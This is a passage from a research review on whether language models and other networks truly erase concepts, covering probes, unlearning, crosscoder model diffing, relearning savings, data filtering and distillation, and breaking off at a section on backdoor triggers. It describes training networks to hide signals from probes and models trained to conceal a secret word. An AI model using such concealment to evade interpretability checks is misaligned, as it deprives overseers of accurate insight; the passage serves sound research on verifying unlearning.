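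| Alignment of three attention heads | 0.00003 | 1.38 | 83% | 83% |
| Alignment of whole layers | 0.0007 | 1.42 | 19% | 81% |
| Clean network | 0.000007 | 1.40 | 53% | 53% |

The network that imitated the clean one is the most informative case. Both networks predicted other text about equally well and gave the secrets almost no probability, yet the probe reached 92% on the imitating network and 53% on the clean one. Under the definition used here, the memory was therefore not erased. But the probe only detects that an opening belongs to a memorised text and cannot recover the rest, so the network may have lost the secret itself and kept only a sign that there had been one.

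The results for Pythia-70M are harder to interpret because, with only seven texts, a probe can reach high accuracy by chance. Four published unlearning methods left the probe's last-layer accuracy between 86% and 93%. One of them, gradient ascent, greatly reduced recall but ruined the model. When the researchers shuffled the labels to test for chance and took the best layer, the top 5% of results reached about 93%.

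### How a probe can fall below chance

Probe-geometry alignment trains the network to hide the difference that the probe detects. For each memorised text and its control, it adds the penalty

(ŵ · (h_memorised − h_control))²,

where ŵ is the probe's direction, rescaled to length 1. The researchers refit this direction during training because it moves, and they also train on ordinary text to protect the network's other abilities.

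In the small transformer, a new probe then classified only 19% of the texts correctly. Reversing its answers makes it right 81% of the time, so its low accuracy doesn't mean that the network had erased the secrets. In one test on Pythia-70M, the probe got every text wrong. Rupa and Andy conclude that alignment reversed the signal without removing it.

Testing on one held-out text at a time may also cause some of the reversal. Suppose three memorised texts have values of 1, −0.5 and −0.5 along some direction, and their controls have −1, 0.5 and 0.5. Both groups average zero, as the penalty is meant to ensure. A probe trained on the last two pairs learns that memorised texts have negative values, so it gets the first pair wrong. A probe trained on the first pair and one of the others learns the opposite and gets the remaining pair wrong. The probe therefore misclassifies every held-out pair,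 even though the memorised texts share no common direction. In that case, reversing the answers would overstate how much of the memory survived. Testing the probe on memorised texts that were not used in the alignment would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Does a silenced probe mean erasure?

Another of their experiments shows most directly that it does not. In the fourth layer of Pythia-70M, they removed the probe's direction from every hidden state:

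h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ.

The probe's advantage in that layer fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model still recited the memorised texts. Its average log-probability per token fell by at most 0.116, so a typical token remained at least 89% as probable as before.

A different probe may still detect a concept that the original probe misses. On Pythia-70M, alignment targeted only the last token, and a probe that averaged the hidden states over all tokens still scored 91–96% in the middle layers. Extending the alignment to these averages lowered that probe's score to 55–57%, but the best non-linear classifier reached 70–79%. With so few texts, this is not strong evidence that a trace remained.

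Rupa and Andy also retrained edited versions of the small transformer on a secret until its probability exceeded 90%.

| Weights edited | Steps to recover the secret |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Value weights in attention | 1 |
| Feed-forward layers | 3 |
| Value weights and feed-forward layers | 3 |
| Token embeddings | 2 |

These differences are too small to mean much, especially since the table lists the unedited model as needing two steps even though it already recited the secret. The table also has no figure for a model that never learned the secret. Training the edited model for fifty steps on text that did not contain the secret did not bring it back.

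The last row of the table may still show a probe failing to detect information that the network retains. In a separate test, zeroing the secret's token embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent its tokens when they enter the network, reduced the probe's accuracy to exactly 50%. If the relearning experiment used the same edit, the probe detected nothing in a network that relearned the secret in two steps.

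Secrets planted by fine-tuning may leave different traces in a model from texts memorised in pre-training, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on them. Rupa and Andy trained a probe on texts that Pythia-70M had memorised in pre-training and tested it on a secret they had added by fine-tuning. The probe did no better than chance in almost every layer.

### Feature dictionaries

A probe can only look for a concept that the researcher has already chosen. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a dictionary of directions from a large number of hidden states, and approximates each state as

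h ≈ Σ zᵢ dᵢ.

Each direction dᵢ is called a feature, and zᵢ measures how active it is. The dictionary usually has more features than the hidden state has dimensions, but only a few are active at once. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

A crosscoder extends this to two models. It processes the hidden states that both models compute for the same text and finds a single set of activities zᵢ, but gives each feature a separate direction in each model. Comparing models in this way is one form of model diffing. The relative lengths of the two directions indicate where a feature belongs:

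Rᵢ = ‖dᵢ original‖ / (‖dᵢ original‖ + ‖dᵢ fine-tuned‖).

If Rᵢ is close to 0.5, both models have the feature. If it is close to 1, only the original model appears to have it, and if it is close to 0, only the fine-tuned model does. For example, if a model were fine-tuned on customer-service transcripts and a feature for legal threats had an Rᵢ near 1, that might suggest the model had lost the concept.

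A crosscoder's training can make Rᵢ misleading. Some crosscoders keep most features inactive with an L1 penalty, which grows with a feature's activity and the lengths of its directions. Suppose a feature has an activity of 1 and its direction in one model would ideally have length a. If the crosscoder uses length x instead, the loss is (a − x)² for the inaccuracy plus x for the penalty. This total is lowest at x = a − 0.5, or at zero if a is below 0.5. A concept with an ideal length of 4 in the original model and 0.4 in the fine-tuned one gets lengths of 3.5 and 0. Rᵢ is then 1, so the concept looks erased even though a tenth of its original strength remains.

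The crosscoder may also split one shared concept into separate features for the two models. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that these problems produced features that falsely appeared to exist only in a chat model. It introduced latent scaling, which measures how well a feature explains the other model's hidden states when the feature's strength can vary. It also found fewer false differences with BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active features and has no L1 penalty.

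### What model diffing catches

Even without this penalty, a crosscoder can miss small changes because it can use only a limited number of features at a time and mostly uses them for common patterns that both models share. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) reserves 80% of the dictionary for differences and trains those features to predict how each hidden state changed.

They tested this on ten narrowly fine-tuned models, which had learned, for example, false facts about baking or how to give risky financial advice. In each model, they examined the three features most specific to the fine-tuned version. The method succeeded on a model if at least one of these features could change the relevant behaviour and the texts that activated it fitted that behaviour. It succeeded on all ten models, while the best earlier crosscoder succeeded on six. When they compared two identical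 models, every reserved feature had a relative length between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not find false differences.

Kassem and colleagues also added these features to the original models, and this sometimes produced the fine-tuned behaviour. For harmful advice, they take this as evidence that the original model already had a latent capability. But adding features also made an original model agree with a false claim it otherwise rejected, that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. The model probably never held that belief, so adding a feature may introduce an answer that wasn't already in the model, as well as reveal one that was.

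In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) subtracted the original model's hidden states from the fine-tuned model's on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens. Adding this average to the hidden states as the model wrote made its output resemble the fine-tuning data. They then gave these results to another language model, let it send five prompts to the two models, and asked it to identify the subject of the fine-tuning. It identified the broad subject for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models, which had 1 to 32 billion weights. With 50 prompts but none of these results, it succeeded for only 39%.

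Removing the average difference made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data but better on general text in two of three models. That difference resembles the common shift that Palit and colleagues removed from their models, since in both cases narrow training shifted hidden states for unrelated text.

The traces faded when the training data became more varied. Adding one general text for every ten fine-tuning texts greatly weakened them, and when the two were mixed equally, the language model no longer reliably identified the subject. The kind of broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant left few or no detectable traces. These methods may therefore miss much of what later training changes in commercial chat models.

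Probes and feature dictionaries can sometimes find a word that a model has learned to conceal. Blasi Núñez and colleagues examined models trained for a guessing game in which the model gives hints about a secret word but must not reveal it. They translated the differences between hidden states into words and recovered the secret for most of these models, often from tokens that came before the user's message. But this training revolved around the secret word, so the result may not hold for a word that is absent from later training, as "subpoena" might be from customer-service transcripts.

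In these tests of model diffing, researchers mostly looked for what fine-tuning had added. To find a concept that fell out of use, they would also need to examine features that became weaker. An L1 penalty can make such features look as if they had disappeared.

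## How quickly a lost concept is relearned

To put a number on a relearning test, researchers can count the training steps that the model and its comparison model each need to reach a chosen score. The relearning savings are

S = 1 − (steps to relearn) / (steps for the comparison model).

If the customer-service model needs 40 steps to use "subpoena" correctly again and the comparison model needs 400, S is 1 − 40/400, or 0.9. If both need 400 steps, S is 0. S is negative if the customer-service model is slower, which can happen when retraining must first undo a strong penalty on the word.

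### What inflates the savings

Suppose nothing of the concept survived, but the figure of 400 steps comes from a run with a low learning rate, and the researcher retrains at a rate ten times higher. If the model then learns ten times as much per step, it needs 40 steps to learn the word, and S is again 0.9. Both models must therefore train on the same text with the same settings.

General skill and related knowledge inflate S too, unless the comparison model has them as well, as the invented example shows.

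| Comparison model | Steps to learn "subpoena" | S if relearning takes 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 400 | 0.9 |
| Knows English but has read no legal text | 100 | 0.6 |
| Knows about courts and police but not "subpoena" | 50 | 0.2 |

Only the last row isolates what the model had retained about "subpoena" itself. Jain and colleagues used a comparison model of this kind when they retrained models to write plot twists, but Rupa and Andy's table of relearned secrets did not include one.

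### Deleted grammar rules

Luo and colleagues measured relearning by taking copies of the network from many points in fine-tuning and retraining each on their full artificial grammar. They counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45% of the rules in its output at a given level, close to their 50% share in the full grammar. As a baseline, they trained the same network from random weights.

After the network stopped using the deleted rules in its output, but before its representations of them decayed, it relearned levels 2 to 4 faster than a randomly initialized network learned them. The advantage was larger at higher levels. It shrank as fine-tuning continued, and by the end the network relearned only the level 4 rules, which expand the root, faster than the random network. Levels 1 to 3 took longer to relearn than to learn from random weights, so their S was negative.

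Level 1 rules, which produce pairs of neighbouring tokens, were an exception. A random network learns them in very few steps, and the fine-tuned network always took longer because it first had to undo the suppression. A negative S therefore doesn't show that a network contains less information about a rule than one with random weights.

The same problem affects the higher levels, where relearning began to slow down while a linear probe could still read the symbols behind deleted rules almost perfectly. Luo and colleagues point out that fine-tuning was still making those rules less probable, which left more for relearning to undo. So relearning time depends on both how much of a concept survives and how strongly training has suppressed it.

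The comparison with a random network also favors the fine-tuned network, which had retained half of the rules. This may explain some of its early advantage, but can't easily explain all of it, because the network still had those rules at the end, when most of the advantage had gone. A network trained only on the retained rules would be a better comparison. The relearning results come from a single random seed.

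### A lost language

The bilingual experiment had a better baseline, a model that had only ever learned English. Luo and colleagues took models that had trained on English alone for 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 steps, retrained them on mixed English and French documents, and tracked how well they predicted French sentences. The model with 100 steps of English returned to its original level almost immediately, but those with 1,000 or more needed nearly as long as the baseline, so S fell from close to 1 to close to 0.

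The English-only model learned French faster than a network with random weights. Comparing the model that had lost its French with the random network would still have shown that it relearned the language considerably faster, but nearly all of that advantage would have come from knowing English.

Smaller savings can last much longer. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition models on one language and then switched them abruptly to another, as happens to children adopted abroad. After 4,000 steps of French, a model that had started with German processed German speech so poorly that a decoder trained on German predicted the next piece of text with 25.9% accuracy, only 0.5 points above its accuracy with shuffled input (25.4%).

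After much more training on French, the model relearned German to 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than a model trained only on French, an S of about 0.14. It also needed 12.8% fewer steps than a model that had started with English, so having first learned a related language explains little of the advantage. Luo and colleagues' result doesn't rule out savings of this size, since their model took about as long as the English-only one but may have been slightly faster.

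To find where the savings came from, Plantinga and colleagues swapped groups of layers between the two kinds of model. The advantage shrank most when they swapped the lowest layers, which process sound before the network identifies the units of speech. The model had probably kept acoustic features useful for German, and perhaps no German words. Savings on a whole language may therefore come from retaining a small, basic part of it.

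### A single fact

A model may relearn a fact quickly because it recognises the name, the answer or the form of the question. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) separates these effects from knowledge of the fact itself. Zhou used three training histories for 576 invented facts, such as that the element of Myrorak is zoridium. In one history, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned the fact. In another, it saw the name and the answer just as often, but never together. In the third, it learned a wrong answer to the same question. Zhou rotated each fact through all three histories, so that it served as its own comparison.

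Zhou then trained all the models on about 3,000 other new facts for 100 steps, retrained them on each original fact separately, and counted the steps until the right answer had a probability of 90% among eight possible answers. The models that had once learned the fact needed about 0.69 fewer steps than those that had seen the name and answer apart. Entirely new facts took 3.7 to 4.0 steps, so this was a reduction of about 18% relative to learning a new fact. Learning a wrong answer gave no advantage, which suggests that practice with the question did not cause the difference.

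These savings are small, and the model had only partly forgotten the facts. When retraining began, the odds of the right answer were still about one and a half times as high for the previously learned facts as for the others. The savings remained after statistical adjustment for this head start, but Zhou found no way to remove it without ruining the model. The percentage saved also depends on the learning rate and on how easy the facts are to learn.

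Zhou planned to begin retraining only when models with different training histories gave nearly identical answers. This proved impossible, partly because even two models with the same history but different random seeds differed by more than the planned margin. A single comparison model may therefore differ from the model under test by chance, so researchers should train several.

### Testing on facts the retraining did not contain

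Deeb and Roger argue in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) that relearning time usually lacks a reliable baseline. Some unlearning methods are also designed to slow later training, which makes the number of training steps even less informative. Their alternative resembles Hinton and Plaut's experiment, in which retraining on ten old pairings improved the other ninety.

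They start with facts that a model knows and that reveal almost nothing about one another. For instance, knowing the year Juan Carlos I became king of Spain doesn't help anyone guess when Pac-Man came out. They try to make the model unlearn all of these facts, then retrain it on four fifths of them and test it on the rest. As in Zheng and colleagues' test on invented people, the retraining data include none of the test answers.

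The definition of removal behind this test is strict. If θ stands for the weights before unlearning, U(θ) for the weights afterwards and Y for the answer to a question, the information is gone only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I, the mutual information, measures how much the weights reveal about the answer. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Had it dates from 1949 instead, the weights after successful unlearning should not differ in any predictable way.

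Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods. One raises the model's prediction error on the facts, another disturbs its hidden states, and the third trains it on wrong answers. The researchers unlearned the facts as plain sentences but used multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, with 628 questions for the first and 157 for the second. They then calculated

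recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

The recovery rate was above 88% with all three methods for dates of twentieth-century events and for general exam questions, both of which the model had learned in pre-training. The rate for the birthdays of invented people, which the model had learned in fine-tuning, was high with the method that disturbs hidden states but below 35% with the other two.

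A rate of 35% overstates how much knowledge was recovered, because guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy. Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never learned any of the birthdays, and its best accuracy on the test questions was 31.2%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, then two of the methods left little knowledge of them that this test could detect.

The researchers suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pre-training does, which would make fine-tuned facts easier to remove. They tested only one set of fine-tuned facts, so this is uncertain. If they are right, many experiments on forgetting, including Zhou's, may underestimate how well knowledge from pre-training survives, because they use facts taught by fine-tuning.

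### How far to trust the split

In an earlier version of the birthday data, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining seemed to recover the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced the repeated names. Most of the recovery then disappeared for two of the methods, which changed the conclusion.

They also checked that the test works when the facts are definitely still in the model. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, froze those layers, and trained the second half to conceal some birthdays while still giving others. Accuracy on the concealed birthdays fell to 35%. Retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%, so the test can detect concealed facts even when the model still gives others of the same kind. It might still fail if a model concealed each fact in a different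 part of the network, so a low recovery rate doesn't prove erasure.

Retraining may also improve answers for reasons unrelated to surviving knowledge. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions about some invented people significantly raised accuracy on questions about others. Facts about one person shouldn't reveal facts about another, but the model may learn the question format or patterns in the wrong options. The model never taught the birthdays controls for this effect, but no such control exists for the historical dates because Llama 3 learned them in pre-training.

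Later work has used the design to compare unlearning methods, but this is not an independent replication of the original results. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) uses the invented birthdays, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses the historical dates with the same 80/20 split. Both measure recovery as accuracy after retraining minus accuracy before it, which can rank methods differently from Deeb and Roger's ratio.

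Suppose the original model scores 80%. One method lowers this to 75%, and retraining restores it to 80%. Another lowers it to 30%, and retraining raises it to 50%. The first method has the smaller gain, 5 points against 20, although it removed almost nothing. Its recovery rate is 100%, compared with 63% for the second. The gain is therefore meaningful only alongside the accuracy before retraining, which both papers also report.

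### What counts as recovery

The savings, S, depend on the score that counts as recovery. Suppose a model reaches 50% accuracy after 10 steps of retraining and 95% after 90, while the comparison model takes 100 and 120 steps. S is then 0.9 at the 50% threshold and 0.25 at the 95% threshold. The first figure might reflect a quick return of rough associations, and the second the slower recovery of details. Researchers can avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the whole learning curve.

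The type of question also matters. Luo and colleagues required the network to write the deleted rules, whereas Deeb and Roger's model only had to choose among four options. A model can choose correctly by giving the right option a slightly higher probability than the others, even if it could not have produced or explained the answer. In one small 2026 study, only 40% to 47% of the answers that had become correct were judged to be backed by sound reasoning.

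A slight preference for the correct answer can still be good evidence that part of a concept survived, provided that a model without the knowledge doesn't show the same preference. It is much weaker evidence that the model can use the concept again. If the customer-service model picks "subpoena" from four words for an order to appear in court, it may have kept part of the concept. Retraining has restored ordinary use of the word only if the model also uses it correctly, without a list of options, when a customer describes receiving such an order.

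## When knowledge is really lost

Retraining brought back little in Luo and colleagues' results for French and in some of Deeb and Roger's for invented birthdays, so networks do sometimes erase what they have learned. Old knowledge can disappear because the network has no room for it alongside the new, or because nothing in the later training protects it.

### Running out of room

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a modern language model can store 2 to 4 bits per weight, so a model with six million weights would hold 1.5 to 3 megabytes. They pre-trained models of this size on mixtures of English and Spanish until the models stopped improving, and no mixture gave a low prediction error in both languages. A network that can't learn two languages well together also can't keep both when it learns them one after the other.

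They then fine-tuned two such models on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on the earlier kind of text. The model pre-trained on 20 tokens per weight improved in Spanish without getting worse at English, while the one pre-trained on 17,000 tokens per weight lost some English for every gain in Spanish. The first model was worse at English to begin with, so it also had less to lose. But among models of different sizes with the same pre-training error, the larger ones forgot less, which supports the explanation based on capacity.

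With a weak penalty, every model reached the target score in Spanish but forgot a great deal of English. A strong penalty reduced the forgetting, but the smallest and most heavily trained models then failed to reach the target within 100 passes through the data.

These experiments measured only how well the models predicted English text, so some of what the models seemed to lose may have remained latent. A full network must lose some information to store more, but that doesn't tell us whether it loses the meaning of "subpoena" or the spelling of rare surnames. Marek and colleagues also estimated capacity indirectly, from a model's size and prediction error, and most of their models had at most 46 million weights. Capacity probably wasn't the limit in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, but it may matter for small models in everyday use, since developers train some of them on up to 60,000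 tokens per weight.

### Replaying the model's own text

Spare capacity does not prevent forgetting by itself, because ordinary fine-tuning measures errors only on the new text. A common remedy is replay, which mixes in text of the old kind. Marek and colleagues minimised

L = L_new + λ · KL(p_old ‖ p_new),

where L_new is the prediction error on the new text and λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's predictions on the old text have moved from the original ones. Suppose the original model gives "subpoena" a probability of 10% at some point in a court report, and the fine-tuned model gives it 1%. If we treat all other words as one, the penalty at that point is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.01) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.99), or about 0.14. It is zero if the probabilities stay the same.

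Outsiders rarely have a model's original training text, so the researchers used a frozen copy of the original model to generate a substitute. They gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a text, and it produced passages that resembled pre-training data, such as the start of a medical paper, an essay on Cinderella and Python code. They then fine-tuned the model on Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Without replay, its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge fell. The penalty prevented almost all of this loss and worked equally well on the model's own text and on public training data from another model, OLMo 3.

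When Marek and colleagues instead trained the model to predict the OLMo 3 text in the ordinary way, it forgot more than with no replay. They suggest that this forced the model to learn another kind of text, whereas the penalty only discourages changes to its predictions. In a separate experiment with 205 million weights, LoRA learned less of the new material than ordinary fine-tuning and also forgot more, so freezing the original weights does not always protect what they store.

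Replay also made high learning rates less damaging, so even small models could learn quickly and keep most of their English.

Self-generated replay protects a concept only in contexts that appear in the samples, which is a limitation for rare words. A model may seldom write about subpoenas unprompted, for example. If earlier training has already suppressed the word, training on the samples would reinforce that avoidance.

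### When features survive but the readout fails

Replaying a small amount of earlier training data may preserve a network's internal representations but not its outputs. The evidence comes from image classifiers, not language models. In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) trained two sizes of ResNet (a common image network) and a vision transformer on standard continual learning benchmarks, in which a network learns tasks one after another. The networks had 11 to 86 million weights.

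After each task, the researchers stored a share of its images and mixed them into later training. They measured shallow forgetting, the network's drop in accuracy on old tasks, and deep forgetting, the drop in accuracy when a new linear probe is trained on the network's final features. Storing a small share of the images prevented most deep forgetting. Shallow forgetting declined much more slowly as the share grew, and the gap between the two closed only when the researchers replayed nearly all the old images.

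This happens because many different readouts can fit a few stored examples. Suppose each image has two features, and the stored cats all lie near (1, 0) and the stored dogs near (−1, 0). A readout can separate them by answering "cat" when the first feature is positive, or when the sum of the two features is positive. Both rules classify the stored images correctly. But if cats in general vary along the second feature, a new cat might lie at (1, −2). Its features sum to −1, so the second rule calls it a dog. Training makes this worse because it pulls the few stored examples of a class close together, which hides how much the class varies.

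In one variant, Lanzillotta and colleagues compressed the features for 100 classes into ten numbers, because language models also have far more words than dimensions. When each task added new classes and 5% of the old images were replayed, the network's accuracy on old tasks fell by 52 percentage points, while the probe's accuracy fell by 26. Much of the damage was therefore in the readout, but the features had also degraded considerably.

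Their theory describes such features after long training. Without replay, the network eventually responds to images from old classes much as it does to images it has never learned. The signal that still distinguishes the old classes lies in directions the current task does not use, and weight decay multiplies it by 1 − ηλ at every step, where λ is now the strength of the decay. At the settings they used for most of the ResNets, this halves the signal about every 69,000 steps. The theory predicts that any amount of replay preserves some separation indefinitely. It does not cover the start of a new task, when much of the forgetting may begin.

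Networks pre-trained on a large image collection showed almost no deep forgetting, even with very little replay. The probe's success need not show that these networks retained what a task had taught them, because a pre-trained network might separate cats from dogs well even if it had never trained on that task. The result is therefore not clear evidence that pre-trained concepts are hard to erase.

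### Facts that training does not repeat

Facts left out of a language model's later training can decay while similar ones survive. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on codes from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of biological terms in which "nucleus" has the code GO:0005634. They used LoRA to train the model on 400 pairs of terms and codes for 20 rounds, leaving out another 400. Before fine-tuning, the model already knew 43 of the 800 codes, 22 in the training set and 21 outside it.

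During the 20 rounds, the model got 24 of the 43 codes wrong at least once. At any stage, it was about a tenth as likely to start getting a code wrong if that code was in the training set. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio is 3% to 32%, so the size of the effect is uncertain but its direction is fairly clear.

The researchers also tested whether latent knowledge protects a fact from decay. They counted a code as latent if at least one of 50 random samples from the original model gave it correctly. Being latent made no detectable difference to a code's risk of decay, but the confidence interval was too wide to rule out a large effect in either direction. All 43 codes were also the model's first choice at the start, so most would probably have counted as latent.

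Of the 379 codes outside the training set that the model initially got wrong, it got 22 right at some point during the same fine-tuning. It had occasionally produced most of these in the random samples. So training on related facts can bring out weakly stored knowledge as well as damage already accessible knowledge.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi looked only at the model's answers, and they counted a code as lost at its first error even if the model later recalled it. Their result shows that repetition protects recall, but it doesn't show that the unrepeated codes were erased from the weights. The codes also look very alike, which may make them easier to confuse than words such as "warrant" and "subpoena".

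### Erasing a clause from a readable network

To see what an unlearning method removes, it helps to have a network whose stored knowledge is readable. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained two-layer networks on logical formulas such as

(x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₄) ∨ (x₅ ∧ x₆ ∧ x₇ ∧ x₈) ∨ …,

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Each variable is true or false, and the network must answer "true" if every variable in at least one clause is true. A clause plays the part of a concept. We could think of the first one as a legal threat that requires a lawyer, a deadline, a claim and a court.

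After training, some neurons in the first layer have large positive weights on the variables of a particular clause and push the answer towards "true". Other neurons push it towards "false" when several variables are true but no clause is complete. A researcher can therefore inspect the weights to see which clauses the network has stored.

The researchers erased a clause in three ways. Gradient ascent trains the network to make more errors on the clause. The task-vector method first trains the network further on the clause, records how the weights change, and subtracts that change from the original weights. In distillation, a new network with random weights learns to imitate the original network's answers, using only examples of the other clauses. They tuned each method until the network no longer detected the target clause but still detected the others.

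They then retrained the networks for up to 60 rounds on the erased clause, the other clauses or all clauses. They counted a network as recovered once it detected at least 80% of the examples that satisfied the erased clause. The table gives the median number of rounds for networks that recovered and, in brackets, the share of networks that did not recover. It covers formulas whose clauses shared no variables.

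| Erasure method | Retrained on the erased clause | Retrained on other clauses | Retrained on all clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 (0%) | 37 (54%) | 9 (0%) |
| Task vector | 10 (0%) | 14 (17%) | 10 (0%) |
| Distillation | 17 (0%) | None recovered (100%) | None recovered (100%) |

The middle column shows a surprising result. Many networks whose clause had been erased by gradient ascent or the task-vector method detected it again after retraining, even though the retraining contained no examples of it. This may be because both methods had left the weights almost identical to the original ones, with a cosine distance of at most 0.017, so a small change could bring the clause back.

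Kodama and colleagues considered two explanations for that small change. Retraining might move the weights more or less at random, and some random movements would undo a shallow edit. Or it might push them back along the path that erasure had taken, because one neuron often serves several clauses and restoring it for one helps the others. To tell these apart, they compared the change that retraining made with the change that would have restored the original weights. For each neuron and clause, they calculated the parallel fraction,

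‖d_parallel‖ / ‖d‖,

where d is the change made by retraining and d_parallel is the part of it that lies along the line back to the original. If restoring the weights would take a change of (1, 0) and retraining changes them by (0.3, 0.4), the fraction is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6.

For clauses with four to eight variables, random changes would give an average of about 0.3 to 0.4. After task-vector erasure, retraining on unrelated clauses gave values between 0.96 and 1. After gradient ascent, the value was also close to 1 for the target clause, though lower for some other clauses. Kodama and colleagues conclude that retraining tends to restore the original encoding and that random drift does not explain the recovery well.

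The parallel fraction may overstate how specific this movement is. All the variables in a clause play the same role, so erasure might lower a neuron's four weights for the clause by about 0.1 each, and retraining on something else might raise all four by 0.02. The fraction would then be 1 because each change affects the four weights equally. It would also be 1 if retraining lowered all four by 0.02, because the fraction is the same whether the weights move back or further away. The networks' renewed ability to detect the clause is better evidence that the weights moved back. However, the 80% threshold doesn't account for false alarms, so a network could also do better on it by becoming more likely to answer "true" in general.

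The second explanation has some support. When a formula's clauses shared variables, retraining on other clauses restored the erased one faster and in more of the networks. The median fell from 37 rounds to 25 after erasure by gradient ascent, and from 14 to 6 after erasure by the task-vector method. We would expect this if recovery depends on parts that several clauses use.

The distilled networks, by contrast, did not recover the erased clause when trained on other clauses, which is evidence that they had lost it. Their weights were also nearly perpendicular to the original ones, but this is weak evidence of erasure, because a new network could store the same clause in different neurons. The distilled networks did not recover the clause even when trained on all the clauses, including the erased one, perhaps because their new encoding left little room for it. Learning a clause slowly is not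 quite the same as never having known it, and a network trained from scratch without the clause would have been a useful comparison.

### Leaving the material out

The most direct way to keep a concept out of a model is never to teach it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on a restricted technical subject. They pre-trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, some on the full text and others on text with the subject filtered out. To filter it, they used a list of keywords to flag documents. In the strictest version they discarded every flagged document, about 8% of all documents, and in a milder one they had a small language model check some of them first. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities.

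Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the standard multiple-choice questions right, so the models needed a more careful test. When each possible answer was scored separately, the filtered models did no better than chance.

Filtering differed from suppression in how the models responded to later training. The filtered models remained substantially resistant to learning the missing subject through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of training on it, more than ten times what earlier methods applied after pre-training had withstood. Training on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly restored the subject in models that had learned it and then had it suppressed by one of those methods, but did not bring it out in the filtered models.

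However, the filtered models could answer questions on the subject when the prompt included a passage with the answer. They lacked the facts but could still read and reason about them. So answering correctly when the prompt supplies the answer is no evidence that a model remembers a concept. O'Brien and colleagues released both filtered and unfiltered models of the same design, which is rare at this size, and researchers can use the pair as a baseline for erasure.

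Filtering out single tokens may work better than discarding whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), the largest models trained with token filtering were no better at the unwanted subject than unfiltered models trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as pre-training computation increased, so keeping knowledge out of large models may be easier than small experiments suggest. But developers have to choose what to filter before they train the model.

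### Copying the outputs into a fresh network

Distillation offers a way to remove a concept after a model has learned it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first asked whether perfect suppression would be enough. They pre-trained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's probabilities on text in both languages, until their outputs were almost indistinguishable.

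The formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the English-only model when both were retrained on it. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same English-only outputs, learned about as slowly as the English-only model. An experiment with multiplication and division showed the same pattern. This is unusually clear evidence of latent knowledge, because the comparison model had never learned Korean and the models' outputs nearly matched before retraining.

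In practice, nobody has an English-only version to imitate, so Lee and colleagues suppressed Korean with existing unlearning methods and trained a fresh network to imitate the result. The fresh network copied the suppressed model's behavior but not the weights that still held Korean. It therefore relearned Korean much more slowly than the suppressed model did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

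Training a fresh network is expensive, so they also tried damaging the suppressed one and then repairing it. They replaced its weights θ with

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old weights to discard and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains a little noise. The damaged network then learns to imitate the undamaged one. A larger α made relearning slower but the repair longer. At its strongest, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computation, and it required labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training text.

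The method worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about two billion weights. It still made relearning harder, but the model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell by almost 5% on average, and other methods struck a similar balance between preventing relearning and preserving other knowledge. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model too briefly, using text equal to only 0.015% of the original training data.

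Distillation also removes only the knowledge that doesn't show in the suppressed model's outputs. In the arithmetic experiments, it worked less well when the unlearning method had removed the unwanted skill less cleanly. The two-word model with a fixed penalty on "sue" would be a difficult case, because the lawyer's paragraph still brings the word back. A fresh network trained to imitate that model on text with such paragraphs would learn the connection too.

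## How rare triggers reactivate what a model already knows

Some models change their behaviour only after an input that even a careful tester would be unlikely to try, such as a nonsense phrase or an odd way of formatting a question. Researchers call such an input a trigger, and the learned link between the trigger and the model's response a backdoor. A trigger can reveal knowledge that a model does not ordinarily use, depending on how the model learned to respond to it.

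### Planted and generalised triggers

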